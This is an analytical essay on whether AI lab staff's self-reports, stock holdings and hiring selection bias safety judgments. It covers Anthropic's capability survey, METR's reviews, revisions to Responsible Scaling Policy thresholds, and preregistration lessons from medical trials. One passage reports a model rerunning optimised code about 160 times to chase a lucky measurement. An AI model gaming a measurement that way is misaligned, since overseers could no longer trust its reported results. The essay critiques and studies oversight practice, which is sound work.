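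Plowman (2020), in *Do People Really Think They are Alone in a Crowd of Sheep?*, tested whether people see any individual as more independent than a crowd, or only themselves. Of 287 students who owned iPhones, some rated how far other people's phones had influenced their own purchase, compared with the average student at their university. The rest answered the same question about a close friend. On a scale where 4 meant "the same as average", they gave themselves 3.56 and their friends 4.01, so they made an exception only for themselves. This result is also slightly at odds with the idea that survey wording produces such gaps, because the students had read nothing about their friends either.

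These are mostly small studies of students, and ratings of influence are a rough measure. In *Normative Social Influence Is Underdetected*, Nolan, Schultz and colleagues (2008) asked Californians why they saved energy at home. Respondents rated their neighbours' behaviour as the least important reason, yet their beliefs about what the neighbours did predicted their own saving better than any other reason they gave. This correlation could arise because people who save energy assume that everyone does. However, in a field experiment in the same paper, messages about the neighbours reduced energy use the most, although residents found them the least motivating.

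If a trusted colleague thinks a model is safe, that is some evidence that it is, and an official who takes it into account may judge better than one who doesn't. But agreement is misleading when people who defer to a colleague count their own views as separate confirmation. Suppose five people approve a risk report, and four of them have followed the fifth without noticing. The lab then has only one independent judgment, even though five people signed. If the Princeton students are any guide, each of the four will say he approved the report because of its contents.

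### How a company can tilt when nobody changes their mind

In the cases so far, people became biased by arguing for a side or drifting towards a group's views, and a researcher with a record of their earlier views could in principle see the change. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how a company could reach a biased judgment without any such change in its employees.

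The essay starts with a company's financial interests, for which bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad, since the company is worth nothing after either. Suppose a lab must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20% of its market share. If its value is proportional to its market share, it loses 10% of its value on average with the first option and 20% with the second. A lab that cared only about money would therefore risk destroying the world. Its employees would not want that, so one might expect them to refuse.

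Employees may not refuse if the lab has ended up with people who sincerely think the risk is small. Suppose, using invented figures, that the true risk is 10% and 100 possible employees honestly estimate it, some too high and some too low. Those who think the risk is small are more likely to apply, get the job and stay.

| Estimate of the risk | Possible employees | Share who join and stay | Staff |
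|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| 6% | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| 10% | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| 14% | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| 18% | 20 | 0% | 0 |

The 100 people's average estimate of the risk is 10%, which is correct, but the average among the 40 who become staff is 6%. The share who put the risk below 8% rises from 40% of the original group to 70% of the staff. If the lab then chooses its leaders from that 70%, the leaders' average estimate is about 3.7%. Selection alone produces these lower averages, without anyone lying, taking a bribe or changing their estimate.

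The essay suggests that such patterns mostly arise without anyone planning them. Worried people may turn down the job, or leave when their work gets little funding, and managers may promote people whose work obviously helps the business. The essay says the same result can follow when knowledge of a risk depends on three facts known to three teams that rarely talk, so nobody sees the whole. It can also follow when an employee expects that if he objects, the lab will replace him with someone who won't, and concludes that objecting is pointless.

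Courts have long known about a similar problem with expert witnesses. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) mentions the "hired gun", the expert who unconsciously supports his team, and the outlier, whom a litigant chooses because his unusual views are convenient. The outlier can be completely sincere and would have said the same thing to anyone, but the litigant would not have called him if he had held a different view.

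### Why interviews would not reveal it

Suppose someone asks all 40 employees whether working at the lab has influenced their view of the risk. Each can truthfully answer that nobody pressured him and that he thought the same before he arrived. These answers would also be true if the lab had hired people without regard to their views, so they do not help to distinguish a lab whose staff lean one way from a balanced one.

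The other kinds of bias were hard to detect by looking inward, but a sufficiently perceptive person might have managed it. Introspection can't reveal selection bias, even for the people who reported so accurately how they chose between rental homes, because the bias lies in how a lab's staff differ from people who don't work there. An interviewer who speaks only to the staff can't see that difference. Agreement among the staff is no reassurance either, since a lab that selects for a belief will have many staff who hold it.

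### How much selection there is, and how to tell

According to the essay, these possible mechanisms play some role in real AI companies, but how large a role is an open question, and a company's internal dynamics could even promote responsible behaviour overall. Selection could favour caution if worried people joined a lab to make it safer.

In a comment under the essay, someone writing from inside OpenAI calls selective hiring "very real". The commenter says that many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join the company, and that those who care a lot often leave, in large part because of stress. The commenter also says that promotions and resources go to work that is obviously useful to the company, but doubts that keeping teams apart makes much difference and says that people don't really get fired for caring about extinction. This is one person's guess about one company,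 but it is somewhat more credible because it does not simply endorse the essay.

Another commenter suggests that people might join a lab and stay because they believe it should survive, since a less responsible rival would otherwise take its place. That belief may be true of a particular lab, but the commenter worries that people at so many AI companies hold it about their own. They cannot all be right if the rivals they fear are one another.

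The main objection is that a sufficiently indirect mechanism can explain away any evidence. If a lab showed that its interviewers never ask about risk, a critic could answer that they select for "culture fit", which goes with optimism. If culture fit turned out not to matter, the critic could propose something subtler. A suspicion that no result could disprove is no better as evidence than a denial that every biased person would make. The discussion under the essay raises this problem but doesn't solve it.

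The claim that a lab selects for people with a certain belief can be tested if the belief is specific enough, such as an estimate of a particular risk. The lab could ask all applicants for their estimates and hide the answers from the people who make hiring decisions. It could then compare the estimates of those it hired, those it turned down and those who declined an offer, and later compare those it promoted with those who left. This would miss people who never applied, so the lab would also need estimates from researchers elsewhere. A large difference would not prove the staff wrong, because people who understand the technology better might be both more likely to join and more accurate. If the groups gave similar estimates, critics would have to give up the claim.

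## Where AI labs rely on the self-reports of their staff

An AI lab can ask the people who work with its model every day how capable it is. Anthropic did this in February 2026, and its finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research rested mainly on the opinions of 16 of its technical staff. Nobody asked them about their stock or their loyalties, but anyone who relied on the finding had to trust their opinions of the model, much as one has to trust an official who says he is unbiased.

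### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's policy then had a capability threshold called AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had built automated tests to show when a model fell short of this threshold, but most of them could no longer show this for Opus 4.6. The model scored 0.613 on one suite of research tasks, where only a score below 0.6 would have indicated that it fell short. On another task, it used an experimental set of tools to make code run 427 times faster. Anthropic had treated a 300-fold speedup as equal to 40 hours of expert work.

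Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey. The company asked the 16 respondents whether the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the software and tools around it. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

Several of the last five had given other answers that fitted badly with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and said that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in its February *Risk Report* (2026) that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

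METR found that this was not quite accurate when it examined the evidence for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. One of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

| | Unlikely | Likely within three months | Already possible | No direct answer |
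|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After the follow-up | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Published summary | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording. One answer out of 16 would not have changed the conclusion, but the summary also left out the five worrying first answers, which Anthropic had published in the model's system card.

In the system card, Anthropic also called the case for ruling out the threshold more tenuous than for any previous model and placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone". But in the summary of the risk report, it described the model as far from able to automate research and rated the risk "very low". The two documents addressed slightly different questions, since automating all of a company's research is harder than doing one entry-level job. Still, someone who read only the summary would have been more confident than the people who ran the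 tests.

### METR's objections

METR's most damaging criticism of the survey concerns its answer options, not bias. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have ticked the same box. If all 16 respondents had put it at 40%, the result would still have been unanimous, but few people would find a 40% chance reassuring. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

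The survey also made it fairly clear which answer the company expected. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is the safety level above the one at which Anthropic released the model, and Anthropic told staff at the start of the survey that their answers were one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought it plausible that this wording nudged people towards understating what the model could do.

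The choice of respondents also mattered. Anthropic had deliberately included staff from general research and maintenance roles because earlier surveys had concentrated on its heaviest AI users. This was reasonable, since heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. But people who use a model less also know less about it, and their estimates of how much it helped them were lower than in the earlier surveys. METR asked Anthropic to survey more people in future and report how long each had used the model.

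METR was also concerned about the follow-up, because employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone here, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

A one-sided follow-up can distort a result even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 of the 16 think the model falls short, four think it does not, and a quarter of each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. The first count is then ten reassuring answers and six worrying ones. The lab contacts only the six who gave worrying answers, and the three who had misread the question change theirs. The final count is 13 to three instead of 12 to four, because nobody contacted the worried person who ticked the reassuring box by mistake.

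Anthropic had a sensible reason to question answers that contradicted each other. It could have avoided the problem by contacting everyone, or by checking as many reassuring answers as contradictory ones.

METR classed the framing, the follow-up and the small sample as minor issues. The issues it called significant were the coarse answer options, its doubts about whether staff can judge such things accurately, and gaps in the wider argument. Anthropic had assumed, without arguing for it, that AI research gives early warning of automation in other sciences. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research enormously without automating all of it, for example if models ran and analysed every experiment while people only set the direction. Giving the same survey to sixteen unbiased outsiders would not have fixed these significant problems.

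METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It explains in its summary of the review that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original risk report. But by April, METR had also run its own tests of the model, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. So Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, although METR thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish it.

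Anthropic also had less motive to want this survey result than it would have had if the opposite finding blocked a release. A model that crossed AI R&D-4 required a certain standard of security, which Opus 4.6 already met, and a written case that its developers had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Anthropic had decided to prepare such a document anyway because the result was so uncertain. A formal finding that AI could replace its junior researchers might still have had other drawbacks for the company.

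### Later surveys

In its next survey, in April 2026, Anthropic asked 18 staff about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. This time the company published the answers unchanged, without contacting any respondents, but said it suspected the numbers would fall after a "clarifying dialogue", as they had before.

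Publishing the first answers was an improvement, since readers could make up their own minds about the five. The comparison with February also suggests that such surveys are unlikely to give much warning, because the results barely changed when a much stronger model arrived. About 28% of the staff gave a worrying answer about Mythos Preview, compared with 31% for Opus 4.6, although Anthropic judged the new model's gains to be above its previous trend. The samples were small and the answer options differed, so the similarity could easily be chance.

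The survey also mattered less in April. Anthropic had by then adopted a more demanding threshold, and it concluded that Mythos Preview fell short mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer. After talking to employees and watching them work, the officer concluded that the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic called this an informed decision but conceded that its basis was hard to make clear to outsiders. In that respect readers had to take more on trust than in February, because the main evidence was now one senior person's opinion instead of the counted answers of 16 people.

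Anthropic tried to make up for this with examples. In one, the model finished optimising some code and then reran it about 160 times, mostly to try for a lucky measurement. Such failures are informative, but Anthropic picked them to illustrate the model's limits, so they cannot show how often the model succeeds.

Anthropic also began to track how fast its models were improving across a large set of benchmarks. The scores do not depend on staff opinions of a model, but interpreting them still required the company's judgment. When Anthropic found an above-trend improvement, it had to judge whether AI research assistance was the cause, and it believed that other factors were.

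Over the following months, disagreement shifted to that kind of judgment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, agreed that the risk was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing, among other things, how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. That would be closer to a record of what happens at the company than to a self-report by its staff.

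### Being wrong with nothing at stake

METR came to doubt the accuracy of staff opinions through its own experiments. In a 2025 trial, it gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer with AI.

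The developers in METR's study had no stake in whether they found AI useful. METR paid them by the hour, and nobody's stock depended on their answers. Their mistake was miscalibration, meaning that their estimates were systematically off, which is a different problem from a conflict of interest. Taking away a miscalibrated person's stock doesn't make his estimates more accurate, but timing the work can correct them whether or not he owns stock.

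Misjudgment and self-interest could bias the staff's answers in opposite directions. The programmers in the trial overestimated how much AI helped them. If the 16 Anthropic staff made the same mistake, they overestimated Opus 4.6, and the model was further from the threshold than they thought. Someone who wanted the model to pass as safe would instead have a reason to understate its ability. The trial therefore doesn't support the suspicion that the staff understated it, but it does suggest that their answers were poor measurements. Their estimates of how much the model had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, so some must have been far off unless their jobs differed enormously.

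The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because some people declined to take part, or held back certain tasks, to avoid working without AI. The first trial still gives reason to doubt self-reports, because it compared what programmers believed about their speed with how long they took and found that they were wrong. Programmers who now say that AI saves them time may be right without having become better at judging its effect.

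### The argument over stock

The staff's shareholdings have become a separate dispute from METR's criticisms, none of which depended on who owned shares. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised the sums involved. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the company had more than 5,000 employees and was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. By 28 November its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion.

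An official with a hypothetical 0.001% of the company would have held a stake worth $17.6 million on the first evening and about $10 million nine days later. If a delayed release then took 5% off the share price, he would lose another $500,000. Now that the company is listed, he can look up such a loss instead of guessing at it.

The experiments with commissions suggest that such a stake biases risk evaluators. In those experiments, 15 cents could change how advisers read a clue about a gamble, so it would be surprising if millions of dollars had no effect on how an evaluator reads ambiguous evidence about a model, though nobody has measured this.

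The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced this choice in late 2025, when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He wrote in a public post that he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its stock fall. One reader asked why he was taking stock at all. The reader argued that a person whose job might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe should first make sure that this conclusion would not cost him a fortune.

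Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and said it could do harm in two ways. Stock could distort an employee's beliefs about a risk, and it could lead an employee who sees the risk correctly to put shareholders' interests ahead of the world's. He thought refusing the stock would do much to solve this, though a salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble. He weighed refusing against the good he could do by donating the money, and against personal reasons for accepting it, such as security, freedom and helping his family. He decided to accept the stock for the time being and keep the question open. The discussion also covered whether labs should pay safety staff in cash.

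His answer is unusual because he did not claim to be immune to the stock's influence. Readers can learn little from it about whether the stock will affect him, and he did not pretend otherwise. It also shows that a person can see a conflict clearly and still have understandable reasons to keep it.

An Anthropic employee in the same discussion made the stronger claim that his personal stock had little effect on his decisions. He had pledged half of his shares to charity, and he granted that this gave him an altruistic reason to want the company to succeed. But he said his colleagues held far more stock, much of which would go to causes he also cared about. He estimated that without any shares of his own, his altruistic incentive would still have been 99% as strong.

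His argument about what would change if he gave up his shares is partly convincing. His charitable stake in the company includes his colleagues' charitable stock as well as his own, so if his own is about 1% of the total, giving it up leaves 99% of the stake in place. But this also means that his charitable interest in the share price is about a hundred times larger than his own pledged holding. He has shown that selling his shares would not remove any bias he has, but he has left open whether he is biased.

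The sum also leaves out the stock he has not pledged. He expected to donate most of that too, but people usually feel the loss of their own money more than a loss to a fund that their colleagues control. Donation matching complicates this further. According to a participant in the discussion, Anthropic matches earlier employees' stock pledges three to one, on up to half of their holdings, and later employees' pledges one to one, on up to a quarter. If the match is also in stock, an early employee who pledges $1 million of stock has $4 million of charitable money that depends on the share price.

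The employee also said that when he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, he did not notice his stock influencing him. Another participant replied that not thinking about a financial loss is poor evidence that it has no effect, and the experiments on introspection support this. The employee added that a person driven by money would put more effort into avoiding tax than he did. This is better evidence because it concerns what he does. The pledge is also better evidence, and it is legally binding for at least one employee in the discussion.

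He also thought that his social and professional surroundings biased him far more than his shares. This fits the experiment in which agents paid a flat fee came to favour their clients, although no study has compared the two influences at a lab. He conceded that readers who did not know him had no reason to accept his word.

### When a statement costs the speaker something

Reassurance from a shareholder is weak evidence because he would be inclined to give it anyway. Alarm from the same person is stronger, since he has a reason to keep quiet. Suppose, with invented figures, that shareholders on a lab's staff call a safe model safe 95% of the time and a dangerous one safe 60% of the time. The likelihood ratios for the two statements are then

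$$\frac{P(\text{``safe''} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{``safe''} \mid \text{dangerous})} = \frac{0.95}{0.60} \approx 1.6 \qquad \frac{P(\text{``dangerous''} \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(\text{``dangerous''} \mid \text{safe})} = \frac{0.40}{0.05} = 8$$

A listener who initially thought the model equally likely to be safe or dangerous would put the chance that it is safe at 61% after the reassurance, and the chance that it is dangerous at 89% after the alarm.

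The same reasoning applies in reverse to critics. A campaigner whose income, friends and reputation depend on AI being dangerous may call 95% of dangerous models dangerous, but also 60% of safe ones. When he calls a model dangerous, the likelihood ratio is then only 1.6, compared with 8 when he calls one safe.

This asymmetry has limits. Giving up money to raise an alarm shows that a person is sincere, but sincere people are often mistaken. The loss also has to be real, and a shareholder loses less from an alarm that also advertises a strong model, as OpenAI's finding on Astra did.

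Resignations are also weaker evidence when a lab is large. If each of 5,000 employees at a perfectly safe lab had a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning in alarm in a given year, five would do so on average, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%. At least one such resignation would then be almost as likely at a safe lab as at a dangerous one. An outsider would need to know how many people leave in alarm, what they worked on, and whether the rate is rising to learn anything from departures.

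### Anonymous fears and a resignation

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a November report for Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed that the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

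Such statements are probably sincere because they run against the interests of anyone who holds stock, since a model that stays in the laboratory earns less. But the sources spoke anonymously, so they risked little unless somebody identified them, and some were outside the two companies. They also described the unreleased models as far more powerful than anything on sale, which an investor might take as good news. And two dozen people are a small fraction of the workforce at companies of this size. The report is fairly good evidence that some people who know these models are seriously worried, but weaker evidence of how many are.

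Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. They could well be right, but the bias blind spot would also lead staff who own stock to notice the influence of money on executives more readily than on themselves. Their criticism would be stronger evidence if it were based on particular decisions that outsiders could examine.

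The companies' replies differ in the same way. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back even when doing so was costly. A lab could say this whether or not it meant it. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to improve security. A delay costs money, so it is better evidence than the first statement, although its value depends on how long it lasted and whether the company had other reasons for it.

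Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over AI safety in September 2026, after four months at the company and two months before any of his stock would have vested (become his to keep). He told Mills (2026), in an earlier Axios *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. Most researchers who had resigned from other labs over safety had done so after years of work, and presumably kept their stock.

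A wish for money probably doesn't explain Coxon's decision, since he could have waited two months and made the same announcement as a richer man. He still had interests at stake, including stock in OpenAI, his previous employer and a competitor of Anthropic. Bad news about Anthropic alone might help OpenAI, but Coxon's warning covered the whole industry, so it seems unlikely that he meant to raise the value of his shares. Attention is also a reward, and his announcement drew more than 115 million views. In November he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters, among people who would presumably be disappointed if he changed his mind.

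Critics can absorb the views of their circle just as employees can. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, saying that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed". Adler may be right, but the researchers he knows are no more a random sample than the staff of a lab, and he has a professional interest in the subject because he co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies.

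Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who remains at Anthropic as head of alignment science, responded to Coxon's warning by saying that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger was admitting to a gap in his own area of responsibility, which people rarely do out of self-interest, and he knows the work more directly than most outsiders. Both men could still be overestimating the danger, and because they were colleagues, their judgments are not independent.

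Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. He had just resigned in protest, and examples of past compromises would have helped his case far more, so this statement deserves more weight than the same words from a company spokesperson. But it covers only what he saw in four months.

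## Thresholds fixed before the results are known

A lab can rely less on its officials' word if it decides, before testing a model, which results would stop a release. Medical researchers call this preregistration and record the measure, the analysis and the decision rule before they see any results. An official who owns stock may still want the model to pass, but he has fewer ways to act on that wish, whether or not he notices it.

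### What an early decision takes away

Someone who has already seen the results can choose which test to emphasise, how to read an unclear answer and where to set the threshold. Each choice may be defensible. If the model fails a test, an official may look for a fault in the test, find a real one and set the result aside, even though he would probably not have looked if the model had passed.

Statisticians worked out long ago what a similar freedom does to a drug trial. Suppose that a drug is useless, and that researchers accept a 5% risk of declaring it effective by chance. They check the data five times, after each fifth of the patients, and stop as soon as the result looks significant. If the five checks were independent, the risk of a false positive would be $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. They are not independent, because each check includes the patients from the earlier ones. Let $X_k$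 be the standardised result from the $k$-th fifth of the patients. The result at check $k$ is then

$$Z_k = \frac{X_1 + \dots + X_k}{\sqrt{k}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\left(\max_{k \le 5} |Z_k| > 1.96\right) \approx 0.14$$

The risk has nearly tripled, to about 14%, although the researchers used the ordinary 5% standard at every check and invented nothing.

Safety evidence offers a similar choice between readings. Suppose that a model is dangerous, and that a lab could reasonably interpret its test results in five ways, each with a 20% chance of clearing the model. If the readings are independent, the chance that at least one of them clears it is

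$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

If an official keeps trying new readings of the evidence until he feels it makes sense, and he feels that once the model looks safe, he will clear this dangerous model two times in three. Real readings draw on much of the same evidence, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still be higher than the 20% chance if he had committed to one reading beforehand.

### What registration did for medical trials

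*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-treatment trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. All the later trials had registered their main outcome in the public database ClinicalTrials.gov, and none of the earlier ones had.

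In 12 of the later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If they had been free to present that outcome as the main one, about half of the later trials might have looked like successes, close to the share before 2000.

However, other things changed too. Patients in later trials often had better routine care, which left a new treatment less room to help, and researchers may have found the most effective treatments first. ClinicalTrials.gov opened only in 2000, so some trials published soon afterwards must have begun before they could register there. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether industry sponsorship or the use of placebos explained the drop, and found that neither did. Registration probably explains part of the drop, but comparing two periods cannot show how much.

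Registration also does little if nobody compares the published results with the plan. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and each added about five outcomes without declaring them as new. The team found discrepancies serious enough for a correction letter in 58 trials. The journals published only 23 of the letters, typically after about three months.

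Many large trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who see the results while the trial is running, when the researchers and the sponsor usually can't. The committee applies a stopping rule that the researchers wrote in advance and that accounts for repeated checks. Under one common version with five checks, the committee would stop at the first check only if the p-value was below about 0.000005, and at the last only if it was below about 0.04. This keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%.

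Such rules can also stop a treatment that many people believe in. Doctors had been prescribing hormone pills widely to women after menopause, partly in the hope that the pills would protect the heart. The Women's Health Initiative tested the pills in 16,608 of these women, and in 2002 its monitoring board recommended stopping the trial about three years early. Breast cancer cases had crossed a boundary fixed in advance, and a combined index of harms and benefits also supported stopping. Committees treat stopping rules as guidelines, so the board still used judgment, but it had to judge against a written standard.

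### How Anthropic's thresholds changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began fairly close to preregistration. The change log at the end of the current policy shows that the first version, from September 2023, relied on tests specified in advance and a sixfold safety buffer between a model and the danger level. The company also committed to define the tests for each safety level before it built models that might need them, and not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

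In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. The burden of proof still favored caution, but staff could now choose the evidence after seeing it. In March 2025 the company dropped its commitment to define the next level's tests in advance. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. Anthropic said that the relevant dangers did not depend much on employees stealing a model. That may be right, but a lab should avoid narrowing a requirement just before it has to meet it.

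Version 3.0, in February 2026, went further by dropping Anthropic's promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and states that it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It does promise to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

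The threshold for automated AI research has changed repeatedly:

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: automating entry-level research work, and dramatically speeding up the growth of AI capability |
| February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
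| July 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubled pace of progress, plausibly because of automation, that looks likely to accelerate further |

Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years' progress in one. If AI systems would normally improve ninefold in a year, measured as the equivalent increase in computing power, a doubled pace would mean an 81-fold improvement in that year. In July, Anthropic also decided that the threshold is not crossed if progress would have slowed by half without AI help and AI help only brings it back to its old rate. AI would then have doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been, but the overall trend would not have accelerated.

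The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons changed in May 2026. It had covered models that could significantly help skilled teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It now covers models that can replace the scarce experts such a team would otherwise have to recruit. thezvi worries that this covers only one route to a weapon. But the new wording is stricter in another respect, since it includes weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19, not only those with far worse effects.

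None of this proves that Anthropic reworded a threshold to avoid crossing it. But the last change to the research threshold took effect on 8 July, and the company's August risk report assessed its models as they stood on 15 July. Researchers who redefined a trial's main outcome a week before the assessment date would have to show that they didn't know which way the results were heading. Anthropic's log records when and why the threshold changed, but not what staff already knew about the models' progress.

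### Just below a factor of two

The private version of Anthropic's August report was less definite than the public one about whether AI had doubled the speed of the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a speedup factor just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

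METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This is consistent with METR's judgment that the July models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later examined the company's progress up to October, although much of its evidence remains confidential. Most of METR's team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

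Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index gave an acceleration of about 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The choice of baseline also matters, because Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it was.

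Anthropic had therefore set the threshold at two without specifying enough about how to measure the figure. An analyst could find a reasonable model to put the figure on whichever side of two they wanted. Applying the threshold also requires judging what caused the acceleration. METR subjectively estimated that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration in October, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had not reached a consensus on the causes.

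Under the policy, a doubled pace crosses the threshold if automation is a *plausible* cause. But the policy has no similarly cautious rule for doubt about whether the pace has doubled. With Astra, OpenAI assumed the worse case when it could not rule it out. Anthropic said a factor above two was plausible, so the same approach would have led it to declare the threshold crossed.

Little depended on this in August. thezvi quotes Anthropic's explanation that the threshold is a potential early warning. The danger the company has in mind is much more extreme, a year of capability growth equivalent to having a thousand to ten billion times more computing power. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to get a full external review if its report was heavily redacted, and METR was already reviewing the relevant section. But a warning with little at stake is a good place to practise following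 a rule strictly, because a lab that explains one away will find it easier to do so again when a release depends on it.

### Why Anthropic wants room to judge

Anthropic has given several reasons for making its rules more flexible, some of them good. It argues that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or be too strict for the danger that matters. Its best tests changed so often that asking the board to approve them beforehand became impractical. A requirement to test every three months led teams to run more evaluations instead of better ones, so the company extended the interval to six months. The company had also required a precise safety buffer that the science of evaluation could not yet justify.

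Anthropic's original threshold for autonomous replication illustrates the problem. Models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, at a level Anthropic had chosen in advance, would automatically have required stronger safeguards. By October 2024 Anthropic had concluded that such models did not need those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further investigation. If that conclusion was correct, a company keeping strictly to the original threshold would have spent time and money without making anyone safer.

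The argument about competitors, by contrast, does not depend on learning anything new about tests. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. This could be true, but it also gives officials a respectable reason to continue when a rival is close behind, which is when continuing is most profitable. When Anthropic made the change, it wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, so it had less opportunity to tailor the rule to the result than if it had waited for a hard case.

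thezvi accepts that labs must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he wants them to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count, and to accept some real costs for doing so. In his view, they should require much stronger reasons for a change when a decision is pending. He expects them to do something else: to reword a threshold if a harmless model crosses it, and to act cautiously if an obviously dangerous model technically does not. That would often lead to sensible decisions. It would also make the written threshold nearly useless to outsiders, who would be relying once more on the lab's opinion of what is harmless.

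### A release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also combine preset test levels with an overall judgment. Google DeepMind's levels are alert thresholds, meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical capability level. Both labs have said they might relax their commitments if competitors are less careful. OpenAI reserved the right, in the April 2025 version of its framework, to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming and publicly acknowledging that the risks had changed. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

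The most useful difference is the precedent OpenAI set with Astra for handling ambiguous results, although it does not settle what counts as ruling out a capability.

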